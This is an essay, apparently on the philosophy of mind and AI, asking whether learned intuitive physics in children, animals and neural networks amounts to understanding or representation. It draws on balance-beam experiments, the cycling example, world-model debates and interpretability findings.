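# Does an agent's learned intuitive physics count as understanding?

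## What intuitive physics is and what has to be judged

Intuitive physics is the ability to predict or handle everyday physical events without using stated laws or calculation. People rely on it when they catch a ball, carry a full cup across a room or notice that a pile of books is about to fall. Infants and various animals have some of it. Recently, computer scientists have tried to produce it in neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples by adjusting many internal settings. Researchers disagree about whether an agent with this ability (a person, an animal or a machine) also has some inner model of how things behave, and whether having one would amount to understanding.

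Someone holds a see-saw level with blocks on both arms. A five-year-old, a chimpanzee and a neural network each pick the side that will drop, and when the holder lets go, all three are right. An observer can't tell from this how each of them chose. The child may have compared the blocks' weights and distances from the pivot, or just counted the blocks. The chimpanzee may have guessed, with an even chance of being right. The network may have processed a nearly identical picture during training.

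Researchers have run versions of all three trials. Children get the task more or less as described, but the best-known experiment with chimpanzees reverses it. In *Causal Knowledge in Corvids, Primates, and Children*, Seed, Hanus and Call (2011) describe how Hanus and Call fixed two opaque cups to opposite ends of a pivoting beam, hid food in one and released the beam, so that the cup with the food sank. The chimpanzees then chose a cup, and they could find the food this way. *Do chimpanzees anticipate an object's weight?*, a later field study of nut-cracking, describes the result as the use of a moving visual cue to identify the heavier of two objects. But the chimpanzees worked out where the weight was after seeing which side had dropped, and the experiment didn't test whether they could predict the drop.

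*PhysicsMind* (Mak, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested models that take in pictures and reply in text on multiple-choice questions about levers. GPT-5, which newer models have since surpassed, got 76% right and the older GPT-4o got 55%, while blind guessing would get about 25%. Mak and colleagues suspect that such models rely partly on how a scene looks, so even GPT-5's score doesn't settle whether it understands levers.

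### The see-saw and the torque rule

The psychologists Bärbel Inhelder and Jean Piaget introduced the see-saw as a test of children's reasoning. It is a rigid beam on a central pivot, with equally spaced pegs along each arm. The experimenter stacks equal weights on the pegs while the beam is held level, and the child predicts whether it will tip left, tip right or balance. For *Children's (Mis)understanding of the Balance Beam (Online Edition)*, Filion and Sirois (2021) built a version that used 18-gram metal nuts as weights, with at most five on each peg.

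Schmidt and Ling state one rule that solves every such problem. For each arm, weight is multiplied by distance from the pivot. The arm with the larger product goes down, and equal products balance. The product is the torque, the turning effect of the weight about the pivot. If an arm carries weights on several pegs, their products are added.

Robert Siegler, who made the task a standard test, sorted the problems into six types according to whether weight and distance indicate the same answer. The numbers below are examples of each type.

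| Problem type | Left arm | Right arm | Torques | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | 3 weights, peg 2 | 3 weights, peg 2 | 6 and 6 | balances |
| Weight | 4 weights, peg 2 | 2 weights, peg 2 | 8 and 4 | left drops |
| Distance | 3 weights, peg 4 | 3 weights, peg 2 | 12 and 6 | left drops |
| Conflict-weight | 4 weights, peg 2 | 2 weights, peg 3 | 8 and 6 | left drops |
| Conflict-distance | 3 weights, peg 2 | 2 weights, peg 4 | 6 and 8 | right drops |
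| Conflict-balance | 4 weights, peg 2 | 2 weights, peg 4 | 8 and 8 | balances |

A child who ignores distance and picks the arm with more weights will correctly answer the balance, weight and conflict-weight problems. The child is using a rule of thumb, a simple procedure that gives correct results in a range of cases without tracking what produces them.

The torque rule predicts only which way a beam that starts at rest will turn, not how far or how fast. If both arms were loaded far more heavily but the difference in torque stayed the same, the beam would start to turn more slowly, because there would be more mass to move.

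### State, dynamics and world models

The state of a system is the set of facts that, once known, make its earlier history irrelevant to predicting what it will do next. For the see-saw, these are the weights of the blocks, their distances from the pivot, the tilt of the beam and how fast it is turning.

An agent usually sees only part of a physical system's state. A photograph of a level beam could show a beam at rest or one swinging through the level position. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a closed drawer, which may be unlocked or held by a latch, so the same pull can have different results. The agent has to work out the missing part from what happened earlier or by acting, for instance by tugging the drawer.

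Dynamics means how the state of a physical system changes over time and under intervention. The see-saw's dynamics include what happens when the holder lets go and what would happen if someone leaned on one end. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) defines dynamics similarly but uses "state" for the agent's internal summary of its surroundings. It is better to reserve "state" for the system outside the agent, because otherwise one can't ask whether anything inside the agent matches it.

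A world model is an internal representation of a system's states and dynamics that the agent can use to work out what would happen. It should also cover cases that never occur, so a world model of the see-saw should let the agent work out what would happen if one block in the same load were moved a peg outward. The field often uses the term more loosely. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) notes that in computer vision it often just means a program that generates video or three-dimensional scenes. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, finds no consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict. So when engineers call their system a world model, the label alone does not establish that the system contains such a representation.

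A behavioural test uses only what the tester shows the agent and what the agent does in response, such as saying "left", reaching towards a cup or producing a line of output. The tester does not examine the agent's brain or circuitry.

Some behavioural tests measure prediction, which is working out what will happen, and others measure control, which is choosing actions that bring about a wanted result. An agent can be good at one and poor at the other. In *Preschool physics* an experimenter hid a toy shark under one bowl of a balance and gave the child two jugs, one heavy and one light. To get the shark, the child had to put the heavy jug in the opposite bowl. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) strategically manipulate their environment to deny conspecifics access* describes training in which chimpanzees pulled a rope at either end of a see-saw to tilt it and collect food. Both tasks test control,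 and a chimpanzee could succeed at the rope task by learning that pulling brings food, without any expectation about how beams behave. People can also predict what they cannot control. Many football spectators can see early that a shot is going wide but could not place a shot accurately themselves.

### From Craik's small-scale models to networks trained on video

The idea that people reason by running something inside their heads predates the computer. *What are mental models?* traces it to the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who in 1896 described reasoning as making a diagram of a situation and experimenting on it mentally. The version psychologists and engineers still cite is Kenneth Craik's. Craik was a Cambridge psychologist who, according to the Science Museum Group's *Craik, Kenneth James William*, spent the Second World War working on the human side of control panel and cockpit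 design.

Craik (1943), in *The Nature of Explanation*, divided prediction into three steps. The thinker translates an outside process into symbols, derives further symbols by reasoning, and translates those back into outside events, as when an engineer builds a bridge to a design. He pointed out that machines go through the same steps. Kelvin's tide predictor, an assembly of pulleys and levers, combines oscillations of different frequencies so that its output rises and falls as the water does at a given port. Craik proposed that the nervous system also works on this principle. An organism that carries a "'small-scale model' of external reality and of its own possible actions" can try out alternatives and react to situations before they arise.

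Craik used "model" to mean a physical system with a "similar relation-structure" to the process it imitates. It has to work the same way as that process only in the aspects that matter at the time, and it need not look like it. For a child to have a model of a see-saw, something in the child's head must combine weight with distance as the beam does, but nothing there has to tilt. Because a model may be partial, the question of whether the child has one is incomplete until someone says which aspects are at issue. Craik offered all this as a hypothesis. He called the anatomical and electrophysiological evidence scanty, and he expected any working model to break down somewhere.

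Ullman, Spelke and colleagues recall in *Mind Games* (2017) that early psychological studies of naive beliefs about motion found surprising errors even in simple tasks. For example, many people believe that an object dropped by someone who is walking falls straight down. Later experiments with more realistic displays and actions found intuitions much closer to Newton's mechanics. Meanwhile, researchers studying infants had begun to compare how long babies look at possible and impossible events, which brought agents without language into the discussion.

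Ullman and colleagues propose, in a modern theory similar to Craik's, that people have something like a video game's physics engine, which roughly reconstructs a scene and runs it forward with some random error. They don't claim that this engine accounts for all physical reasoning. People find wheels and other spinning objects hard to simulate, and they can solve some problems by quick qualitative reasoning. *Modeling the Object Representations Underlying Human Physical Reasoning* (Gizdov, Procopio and colleagues, 2026) lists rival accounts, including heuristics, logical rules and the direct use of visual features. Recent evidence suggests that people blend simulation with more abstract methods, depending on the task.

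The same dispute now applies to networks trained on video. Their output can look convincing, but *The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that when two nearly identical scenes had opposite futures, eleven video generators mostly showed the same outcome for both. A model that answers in words did far better on the same pictures.

### Four claims about one correct answer

When someone says that an agent "knows how a see-saw works", they may be making any of four claims, each stronger than the one before:

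1. The agent answers correctly, over some stated range of problems.
2. Its inner workings carry information about the system, so that someone able to read them could tell, for instance, which arm has the greater torque.
3. It uses that information as a representation of the dynamics: some inner condition stands for the loads and how they act on the beam, and the agent gets its answer from it.
4. It understands how the see-saw behaves.

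Evidence for one of these claims does not necessarily support the next, and even the modest claim about correct answers depends on how the tester asks. The usual test asks whether a beam will tip left, tip right or balance. Filion and Sirois instead asked forty children about each arm of the beam separately. Nine of the twenty children aged four and five gave at least one answer that is impossible for a rigid beam, most often that both arms would go down. None of the twenty aged nine and ten did. In the usual test, a child who believes both arms will go down has to pick one of the three answers offered, and will sometimes be marked correct. Wrong answers can also mislead. Seed and colleagues report that great apes immediately chose the unbroken one of two strings or cloths to pull in food, but the same apes did no better than chance when the objects were wooden canes.

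Correct answers may still rest on the wrong information. Schrauf (2010), in *Reasoning about weight in great apes*, objected that the usual task makes one side heavier by adding identical blocks, so a child who counts scores the same as one who thinks about weight. She gave children two objects that looked alike but differed in weight. For some children the heavy one tipped the scale, and for others the scale was rigged so that the light one did. Four-year-olds, but not three-year-olds, learned better when the scale obeyed physics. Presumably the younger children were learning which object worked, without firmly expecting heaviness to be the reason. Similarly, *Modeling Cognitive Development on the Balance Scale Task* describes a 1983 computer program that began with random predictions, learned from its errors and passed through stages much like those of children. It never learned to predict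 the beam completely because it had no concept of torque.

A system can carry the right information without using it. A photograph of the see-saw contains the number of blocks and their distances, and so does the image on the retina of a bystander who is paying no attention to them. Similarly, researchers may be able to read the torque off a network's internal activity even when the network's answer doesn't depend on that information. To show that the network uses it, they would have to establish that the answer comes from the activity carrying the information and would change if that activity changed. There is a separate literature on what else should count as representing.

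Whether having and using a model amounts to understanding is harder to settle by experiment. Kelvin's machine fits Craik's definition of a model, and it produces its output using the parts that correspond to the tide, yet hardly anyone would say that it understands the sea. One could reply that the machine does only one thing, or that the people who consult it are the ones who understand. Either reply adds a condition for understanding beyond having and using a model.

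Requiring the agent to state the law does not help either. Hardiman, Pollatsek and Well studied 22 university students who did not know the torque rule for balance beams. All of them realised early on that weight and distance both mattered. Until they worked out the correct rule, they relied on comparisons with earlier problems, rough estimates and rules that held only in some cases. Whether they understood the balance beam before then depends on how one defines understanding.

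## Decide which sense of understanding is meant

Philosophers use the word "understand" for several different achievements. The students who had not yet found the torque rule had some of these and lacked others, as do most agents whose grasp of physics is in dispute. Accounts of understanding are easiest to compare using someone who is clearly skilled but explains the skill badly. The standard example comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, who observed in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) that he could ride a bicycle with no idea, or an entirely wrong idea, of how he kept his balance.

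### A cyclist who can't say why

To turn right, a cyclist first countersteers, turning the front wheel slightly to the left. According to CycleChaos' *Counter steering*, this moves the wheels out from under the centre of mass, so the bicycle starts to lean to the right. The rider then steers into the lean and goes round the corner. Riders have to countersteer at all speeds, but they notice it more when they go fast.

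How far the bicycle has to lean depends on a balance of turning effects, as on the see-saw. From the rider's point of view, gravity tips the bicycle towards the inside of the curve and the centrifugal effect tips it outwards. If the centre of mass is a distance h from the tyres along the frame, these are equal when mgh sin θ = (mv²/r)h cos θ, which simplifies to

tan θ = v² / (gr)

Here θ is the angle of lean from the vertical, m the mass of bicycle and rider, v the speed, r the radius of the curve and g the acceleration due to gravity. On a curve with a radius of 10 metres, the lean is about 14 degrees at 5 metres per second and about 27 degrees at 7 metres per second.

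Imagine a cyclist who does all this correctly but, when asked, says that the handlebars first move right in a right turn and that a bicycle stays up because its spinning wheels act as gyroscopes. The first answer is wrong, and the second is largely wrong. Engineers at the University of Cambridge explain that gyroscopic forces help with riding no-handed but are not important for stability. Other engineers have built a bicycle with extra wheels that cancel the gyroscopic effect, and it still recovers by itself from a sideways push.

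So the cyclist steers in the opposite direction to the one she describes. Anyone defining understanding has to decide whether her steering or her description counts.

### Abilities to answer, explain and infer

*Understanding Phenomena* (Kelp 2015) divides the literature into two camps. Explanationists think the key to understanding something is knowing an explanation of it. They would say the cyclist does not understand why her bicycle stays up, because her explanation is false. Manipulationists think understanding is an ability to manipulate certain representations, so they would have to find out more about her before deciding whether she understands.

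James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003), a theory of causal explanation, contains a test that suits both camps. Woodward argued that a good explanation lets people answer "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions by saying how the outcome would change if someone intervened on one of the factors. An intervention changes that factor and affects the outcome only through it. To find out how speed affects lean, the cyclist would have to keep to the same curve. If she took a curve with a 20-metre radius at 7 metres per second, she would lean about 14 degrees, just as she did on the tighter curve at 5 metres per second, and she might conclude that speed makes no difference.

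She handles many such changes well on the bicycle, but that doesn't show she knows what a change would do, because she can feel the bicycle tip and correct it without having expected anything. Better evidence would be what she does in advance, such as braking before a tight bend or taking a wider line when the road is wet. This evidence doesn't depend on words, so a tester can also look for it in an infant or a crow.

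Alison Hills's *Understanding Why* (2016) sets a stricter standard. Someone who understands why a thing happens must be able to follow another person's explanation of it and give one in her own words. She must also be able to work out the effect from the cause and the cause from the effect, and to do both in similar cases. The cyclist might follow an explanation, but she would fail most of the other requirements because she would not name a leftward turn of the wheel as the cause of a lean to the right. An animal without language can't explain anything in its own words, so it fails Hills's standard whatever else it can do.

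Morita (2024) discusses Emily Sullivan's objection to Hills that people already need these abilities to know the relevant propositions. If so, understanding why something happens might be no more than knowing why. The dispute makes little difference in the cyclist's case, because the cyclist has a false belief instead of that knowledge.

In 2013 Daniel Wilkenfeld dropped the requirement of words and proposed that to understand a thing is to have a representation of it that one could manipulate mentally in useful ways, such as to draw inferences about it or to control it. A cyclist who lost the use of her legs would still understand bicycles. What counts as useful depends on the purpose, so someone could understand bicycles well enough to commute on one but not to design one. Kelp also lets the purpose matter, but he bases his account on knowledge. He holds that we can truthfully say someone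 understands a thing if she knows enough about it for the task in question.

Wilkenfeld's account is the closest of these to the idea of a world model, and watching the cyclist ride won't show whether she meets it. An inner model of speed, steering and lean that she can vary in her imagination would keep her upright on an ordinary road, but so would trained reactions that turn the handlebars towards the side she is falling to, which brings the wheels back under her.

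Van Kerkhove and a co-author (2021) argue that any claim that someone understands should reduce to a claim that they have certain abilities, and they reject accounts based on an inner state. Their view makes it easier to test whether an agent understands, but it is open to Ned Block's objection that a machine could produce the right outputs by looking them all up in a table.

Unlike the accounts so far, one based on the practice of physicists gives a special place to predictions of the direction of a change. *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (de Regt and Dieks, 2003) proposes that a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculation. Its example is the theory that a gas consists of moving molecules. If someone heats a gas in a closed container, the molecules move faster and hit the walls harder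 and more often, so a physicist can tell that the pressure must rise without calculating its new value. On this account, a directional prediction is evidence of understanding in its own right, although how much a set of such predictions shows depends on how the tester scores them.

Strictly, the criterion doesn't apply to the cyclist, because she has no theory. *Bell Meets General Philosophers of Science* (2025) describes de Regt's distinction between understanding a theory and understanding a phenomenon, which scientists do when they explain it with an intelligible theory. *Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) puts the idea more loosely, as accurate qualitative prediction without precise calculation, and that version can be applied to anyone. The cyclist would do well on some questions, such as whether a tighter bend at the same speed needs more lean, and badly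 on others, such as which way the handlebars turn first.

*On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022) extends the criterion to artificial scientists. The phrase "without exact calculation" then needs careful interpretation, because a neural network does nothing but arithmetic. Presumably it means that the network should not arrive at "more lean" by computing both angles exactly and comparing them. A tester who sees only the answer can't tell whether the network did this.

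### Skill as a form of understanding

Polanyi was willing to say that the cyclist understands, because he identified tacit knowing with understanding, provided that understanding includes the practical comprehension people show when they perform a skill. He argued that a skilled person relies on some things while attending to others. A blind man who is new to using a stick feels it jerk against his hand, but once he has learned to use it, he feels the objects at its tip. He relies on the jerks to attend to those objects, and would lose track of them if he turned his attention back to his hand. The cyclist likewise relies on small movements of her arms and body while she attends to the road. Skilled people normally can't describe what they rely on, so her wrong answer about the handlebars doesn't count against her.

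This account is harder to extend to machines than the bicycle example suggests. Polanyi allowed that a person may be completely unable to become conscious of the things they rely on. He cited experiments in which people learned to silence an unpleasant noise with a muscle twitch too slight for them to feel. But he held that a person is always conscious of what they attend to. A network that steered a bicycle perfectly but was conscious of nothing would have only part of what he described.

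In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle argued against the idea that intelligent action needs a theory behind it. If a cyclist could ride intelligently only by first considering the right instructions, she would need further instructions for considering those well, and so on without end. At some point she must be able to act intelligently without consulting anything. Ryle distinguished this kind of skill from habit because a skilled person learns from each attempt instead of repeating the same action. If the cyclist skids on gravel once and then takes the next gravel bend more slowly and more upright, an observer can see that she has more than a habit.

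Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied in 2001 that knowing how to do something is a kind of factual knowledge. On their view, the cyclist knows in a practical form that a certain way of moving is a way to turn right. If they are correct, she knows a fact about steering left that she would sincerely deny if someone stated it to her. That would be odd, though perhaps not impossible.

In his 2009 essay "Understanding without Explanation", the philosopher of science Peter Lipton took understanding to be the kind of knowledge that explanations provide, especially knowledge of causes, and argued that people can get it in other ways. He had never properly understood why planets sometimes seem to move backwards across the sky until he saw it demonstrated in a planetarium. Someone who learns this way may be unable to put what they understand into words. The cyclist would have understanding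 in this sense if her steering draws on information about causes. Her performance alone doesn't establish that it does, because the trained reactions described above might produce the same performance.

In *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, Stuart adds the condition that the agent must be responsible for having the skills that help it achieve some aims. A cyclist who practised for weeks meets this condition. With a neural network, the responsibility seems to lie mostly with the engineers who trained it.

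Daniel Dennett was less inclined to call any of this understanding. He called it "competence without comprehension", and one of his examples was the termite, which builds elaborate mounds with no idea of what it is building. Similarly, there is a good reason to turn the wheel left first, and the cyclist does so without being aware of the reason. But in *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), Dennett argued that comprehension comes in degrees and is made up of further competences, rather than being an extra ingredient that she lacks. On that view, it would be a mistake to look for a yes-or-no answer about the cyclist. She probably comprehends braking, which she can discuss and plan for, better than she comprehends steering.

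### Meaning and conscious grasp

John Searle denied that the right behaviour is enough for understanding. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagined sitting in a room with an English rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. He follows it so well that people outside take his written replies for a native speaker's, yet he understands no Chinese. A computer program also manipulates symbols only by their form, so Searle concluded that running a program can't by itself produce understanding. Some critics replied that a robot with cameras and motors would be connected to the things its symbols stand for. Searle answered that the cameras would just supply more symbols. Others said that Searle and the rulebook together understand Chinese. He answered that he could memorise the rulebook and still not understand a word.

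Searle would not have treated the cyclist's bad explanations as a failing, because her thoughts about the road are about the road, which is what he found missing in the computer. But he probably would not have said that she understands countersteering. In *Intentionality* (1983) he described a skier who begins by following instructions and, after enough practice, no longer needs them. Searle thought practice had built up physical capacities that made the rules irrelevant, and he rejected the idea that the skier was still following them unconsciously. If cycling is similar, the cyclist has a bodily capacity to countersteer but no representation of how it works. Searle later argued that any mental state must be at least potentially conscious, which ties understanding to consciousness more tightly than the Chinese room argument does alone.

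David Bourget made that connection directly in *The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding* (2017). He distinguished believing something from grasping it. A person who has never seen colour can believe that ripe tomatoes are red but doesn't fully grasp it. Bourget preferred to explain this by the person's lack of a certain conscious experience, rather than by an inability to draw some of the inferences that others can. On this view, the cyclist grasps that she is tipping to the left, because she feels it, but not that the wheels have moved out from under her centre of mass, because she has never had that in mind.

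The tomato example is less decisive than it looks. The person who can't see colour also can't tell by looking whether a tomato is ripe, so they lack an ability as well as an experience. In humans the two usually go together, so it is hard to find a case that separates them.

### Whether a world model is enough

Gupta and Pruthi (2026) argue in *Beyond World Models* that even if researchers found a world model in the cyclist's brain or in a network, it would not amount to human-level understanding. They use three cases from philosophers to challenge the step from "this system tracks the states of things and how they change" to "this system understands", but they don't deny that AI systems can understand.

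Douglas Hofstadter imagines a computer made of dominoes, each of which springs back up after it falls. The operator lines up 641 dominoes as the input and tips the first. The falling dominoes test the number for divisors. If they find one, a signal runs down a "divisor stretch", and if they don't, it runs down a "prime stretch". In this case, a particular domino in the divisor stretch never falls. Someone who tracks every domino can explain this by saying that its neighbours never fell, and neither did theirs, but the better explanation is that 641 is prime.

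Woodward's questions don't immediately expose what is missing here. A perfect tracker of dominoes could simulate inputs of 642 and 643 and correctly predict that the divisor stretch would fall for 642 but not for 643. It could be right about every number and still have no way of saying that 641 and 643 are both prime.

Gupta and Pruthi take another case from Henri Poincaré, who distinguished checking each step of a proof from knowing why the steps come in that order. Don Zagier found a one-sentence proof that every prime number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 is the sum of two squares, as 13 is the sum of 4 and 9. Many mathematicians can easily check this proof but struggle to understand it. A system that only tracks which statements follow from which could confirm every step, but it could not pick out the crucial one or explain why anyone would try it. The remaining case,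 from Karl Popper, concerns Niels Bohr's theory that the electrons in an atom can occupy only certain orbits. Someone can picture those orbits perfectly and not understand the theory if they don't know that Bohr was trying to explain why atoms emit light only at certain sharp frequencies.

One could reply that a world model might include these things as states, such as "641 is prime". Gupta and Pruthi answer that if states can contain anything, no failure of understanding could count against the theory, and that anyone who replies this way has put the understanding into the states before claiming to find it there. This is a fair criticism of the general claim that understanding is having a world model, but it has less force against a claim about one agent. Researchers can investigate whether a given network has an inner state that corresponds to torque, and whether the network uses it, and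 their answer can be wrong.

The three cases also differ in how relevant they are to intuitive physics. People make proofs and theories for a purpose, and understanding them partly means seeing that purpose, but the physics of a leaning bicycle has no purpose. The domino case is more relevant, because an agent could track speed, steering and tilt from moment to moment without anything inside it that corresponds to the general relation between them.

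Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, start from the idea that to understand is to see connections. They distinguish three kinds of understanding by the inner mechanisms that support them, and they think researchers have already found some such mechanisms in neural networks. A network has conceptual understanding when it forms a single inner feature for the different ways a thing can appear, such as various descriptions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. It has state-of-the-world understanding when it connects such features into facts and keeps those facts up to date, as when a network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello tracks the position on the board. Principled understanding is the ability to replace many separate facts with one procedure that generates them.

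Their main example of principled understanding is a small network that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained to add numbers "modulo 113", which means that the count starts again at 0 after 112, like the hours on a clock. So 55 + 71 is 13. The network first memorised its training examples and did badly on others. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, it began to get nearly all the others right too. The researchers examined its inner workings and found that it had turned each number into an angle on a circle. It combined the angles of the two numbers a and b with the standard formulas for the sine and cosine of a sum, and then gave every possible answer c a score of the form

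cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

The score is highest, at 1, when c is correct. With k = 1, the neighbouring answers score 0.998, which is too close to 1 to tell apart reliably. The network therefore added up the scores for five different values of k, and only the correct answer scored high on all of them. By disabling parts of the network at different points in training, the researchers could follow the general method as it formed alongside the memorised answers and then replaced them.

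Beckmann and Queloz argue that this mechanism functionally meets the main conditions philosophers have set for explanatory understanding. It relies on facts of geometry, brings thousands of sums under one principle, and works for sums absent from the network's training data. If they are right, an agent can have the kind of unifying principle that the domino tracker lacks without being able to state it. The same could be true of the cyclist. But the network does not meet Poincaré's demand, because nothing in it represents why the method works.

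Kelvin's tide predictor also adds up oscillations, using pulleys. If the network understands addition, it is not obvious why the pulleys don't understand tides. One difference is that the network learned its method from examples, while engineers designed Kelvin's machine, but that is a fact about the network's past training rather than about what it does now.

*Map Users and Mapmakers* (Wu, 2026) illustrates why the sense of understanding matters with two imagined systems that have the same map of six places and the same procedure for finding routes. They give the same answer to every question about the map, including new questions. Then both receive reports about six places with different connections. One draws a new map and the other keeps using the old one. No test on the first map could have revealed this difference. So a network that has a good model of one physical system may deserve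 full credit for using it, but whether it could learn another is still an open question.

Beckmann and Queloz similarly distinguish crystallised understanding, which a network acquires in training, from fluid understanding, which it would need in order to find a new principle while solving a problem. They thought language models were weak at fluid understanding and pointed to ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles with unfamiliar rules. Models' scores on the test have risen greatly since François Chollet introduced it in 2019, so their reservation is now weaker.

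Their other reservation has held up better. Large models often use several mechanisms at once, some good and some crude. The language model Claude 3.5 added 36 and 59 to get 95 by combining an estimate of about 92 with the output of separate mechanisms for the final digits. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that we can't tell, even from broadly successful behaviour, whether a model is using one unifying principle or many shallow shortcuts. The cyclist may well use a mixture too, with reflexes for a sudden wobble and something more like a model for planning a descent. If so, it would be better to ask which mechanism produced a particular response than whether she understands bicycles.

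### The evidence for each account

Most of these accounts define understanding by what an agent can do or how it is organised internally, so an agent could understand something in these senses without being conscious. Whether it has moral status, meaning that its interests count for their own sake, is a separate question. Many philosophers base moral status on the capacity for feelings such as pain. Newborn babies, for example, have moral status without understanding anything about bicycles. Bourget's account does require an agent that understands something to be conscious, but showing that the agent could suffer would take another argument.

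It therefore helps to say in advance what the agent is supposed to understand (how the bicycle will respond, or why it does) and in which sense. When the dispute is about world models, Wilkenfeld's sense is the most useful because it requires a representation that the agent can use. Woodward's questions are a good way to test for such a representation. The cyclist might understand how her bicycle responds, in Wilkenfeld's sense, but she does not understand why it responds that way, in Hills's sense.

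| Account | Evidence that would count | Could behaviour alone supply it? | Does it imply consciousness or moral status? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woodward | Correct answers about the effects of changes, including changes new to the agent | Yes, if testers can rule out memorised answers | Neither |
| Hills | Explanations in the agent's own words, and correct inferences between causes and effects | Yes, mainly in conversation | Neither |
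| Wilkenfeld | A representation that the agent can manipulate mentally in useful ways | No, it is only indirect evidence | Neither |
| de Regt and Dieks | Recognising the qualitative consequences of a theory without exact calculation | Mostly, but testers must know that the agent did not calculate | Neither |
| Polanyi | Skilled performance in which the agent relies on some things to attend to others | No, because the attending is conscious | Some consciousness; moral status needs a further argument |
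| Ryle | Performance that adapts and improves with experience | Yes | Neither |
| Lipton | Knowledge of causes, even if the agent can't state it | Only in part, because success may have another source | Neither |
| Stuart | Skills that the agent is responsible for having | No, the history of the skill matters | Neither directly |
| Dennett | A wide range of competences, with no sharp threshold | Yes, by degrees | Neither |
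| Searle | States that have meaning for the agent itself | No | At least potential consciousness; moral status needs a further argument |
| Bourget | Conscious experience of what the agent understands | No | Consciousness by definition; moral status needs a further argument |
| Gupta and Pruthi | Seeing the fact or problem that makes sense of the whole | Possibly, for example by picking out the key step of a proof; they set no general test | Neither |
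| Beckmann and Queloz | An inner mechanism that connects many cases and produces the answers | No | Neither |

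## Decide what would count as representing the dynamics

If the cyclist or a neural network has a world model, then it contains a representation, but people use that word loosely. Engineers often apply it to any activity between a network's input and its output, a test that any working agent would pass. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) quotes the philosopher William Ramsey's complaint that this usage reduces the theory that minds represent the world to the theory that something inside them affects the processing.

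### Why a correlation is too weak

A tree in a temperate climate adds about one ring a year, so you can estimate its age by counting the rings on its stump. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) gives this as an example of natural information, which exists wherever one thing varies lawfully with another, whether or not anybody reads it. The rings correlate with the tree's age but don't represent it for the tree, because no part of the tree uses them to determine when to flower or how far to grow.

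The usual measure of such a relationship is mutual information:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

H(X) is the uncertainty about X, in bits, and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. Suppose a see-saw is equally likely to tip left or right, so there is 1 bit of uncertainty about which way it will tip. One unit in a network is active in 90% of the cases where the left arm has more torque and in 10% of the cases where the right arm does. Reading the unit leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the unit carries about 0.53 bits of information about which arm has more torque. Cutting every connection leading out of the unit would not change that amount.

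Mutual information is also symmetric, as Yetman notes. A map of Toronto carries information about the streets, and the streets carry information about the map without representing it. The map also carries information about which inks the printer had in stock, though it doesn't represent them. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) adds that representations can be false, unlike information in this sense. If a drought year leaves no ring and someone counting the rings gets the tree's age wrong, the error is in their inference rather than in the rings.

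### Use, error, structure and detachment

In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), Ramsey argued that anyone who calls an inner state a representation has to explain how it functions as one. Being a link in a causal chain is not enough. A gun's firing pin moves when someone pulls the trigger, and it sets off the cartridge, but it doesn't represent the trigger. For the same reason, Ramsey denied that a nerve cell represents something merely because the cell responds reliably to that thing and passes on a signal.

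Bechtel's standard in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998) is looser. He counts a state as a representation if another part of the system uses it for the information it carries. For example, certain cells in a frog's retina fire when a small blob moves across their field of view. They count as bug detectors, rather than blob detectors, because the frog responds to the firing in a way that would catch a bug. Even by this standard, the use has to depend on the information. In Yetman's example, someone who soaks up spilled milk with a map of Toronto is using the map but not its information about the streets.

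A representation should also be able to be wrong. Most philosophers explain error by saying that a state has the function of carrying certain information and sometimes fails to do so. Bechtel illustrates Ruth Millikan's version of this idea with a radiation-leak detector that has only ever given false alarms. Its alarms still represent leaks because its function is to detect them. In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), Nicholas Shea ties function to the results that a process such as evolution or learning has made a system good at producing. On his account, whether the system represents things correctly helps to explain whether it succeeds or fails.

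It can be hard to say what the function is. A child who always picks the arm with more blocks will get conflict-distance problems wrong, because in those the arm with fewer blocks goes down. Either some inner state of hers misrepresents the torque, or it correctly represents the number of blocks and she is relying on the wrong quantity. If she learned only from see-saws with the blocks at equal distances, the arm with more blocks always had the greater torque, so her history gives no reason to prefer one description to the other.

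Yetman leaves error out of the criteria because a representation doesn't explain success or failure by itself. A walker with an accurate map will reliably get lost if she lines it up with the compass the wrong way round, and a driver whose map is wrong about everything except the highways will do well as long as she stays on them.

Paweł Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski (2017) focus on map-like representations. Like Craik's models, a map has relations that match those of what it represents, so a person can use it to work out a route nobody has marked. In a map-like representation of the see-saw, moving a block outward would shift the inner state in the same direction as it shifts the torque, and moving it two pegs would shift the state further than moving it one.

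Such a match proves little by itself. Tree rings have it, since wide and narrow rings lie in the same order as good and bad growing years. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski therefore require the match to contribute to the agent's success, so that the agent would do worse if its inner map became less accurate. In earlier work, Gładziejewski also required the agent to be able to detect its own errors. This is a further requirement because, as Wu points out, a system can misrepresent something without being able to notice or correct the mistake.

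These philosophers disagree more about detectors than about maps. Shea accepts either a correlation or a structural match, as long as the system uses it to perform its function. Ramsey accepts map-like states but not detectors, and Gładziejewski and Miłkowski argue that the two are different kinds of thing.

Rick Grush sets a stricter condition. A representation must be able to stand in for something that is not currently supplying any input, as a second chessboard does for a player who tries out moves on it. A state that only tracks something while receiving input from it doesn't qualify.

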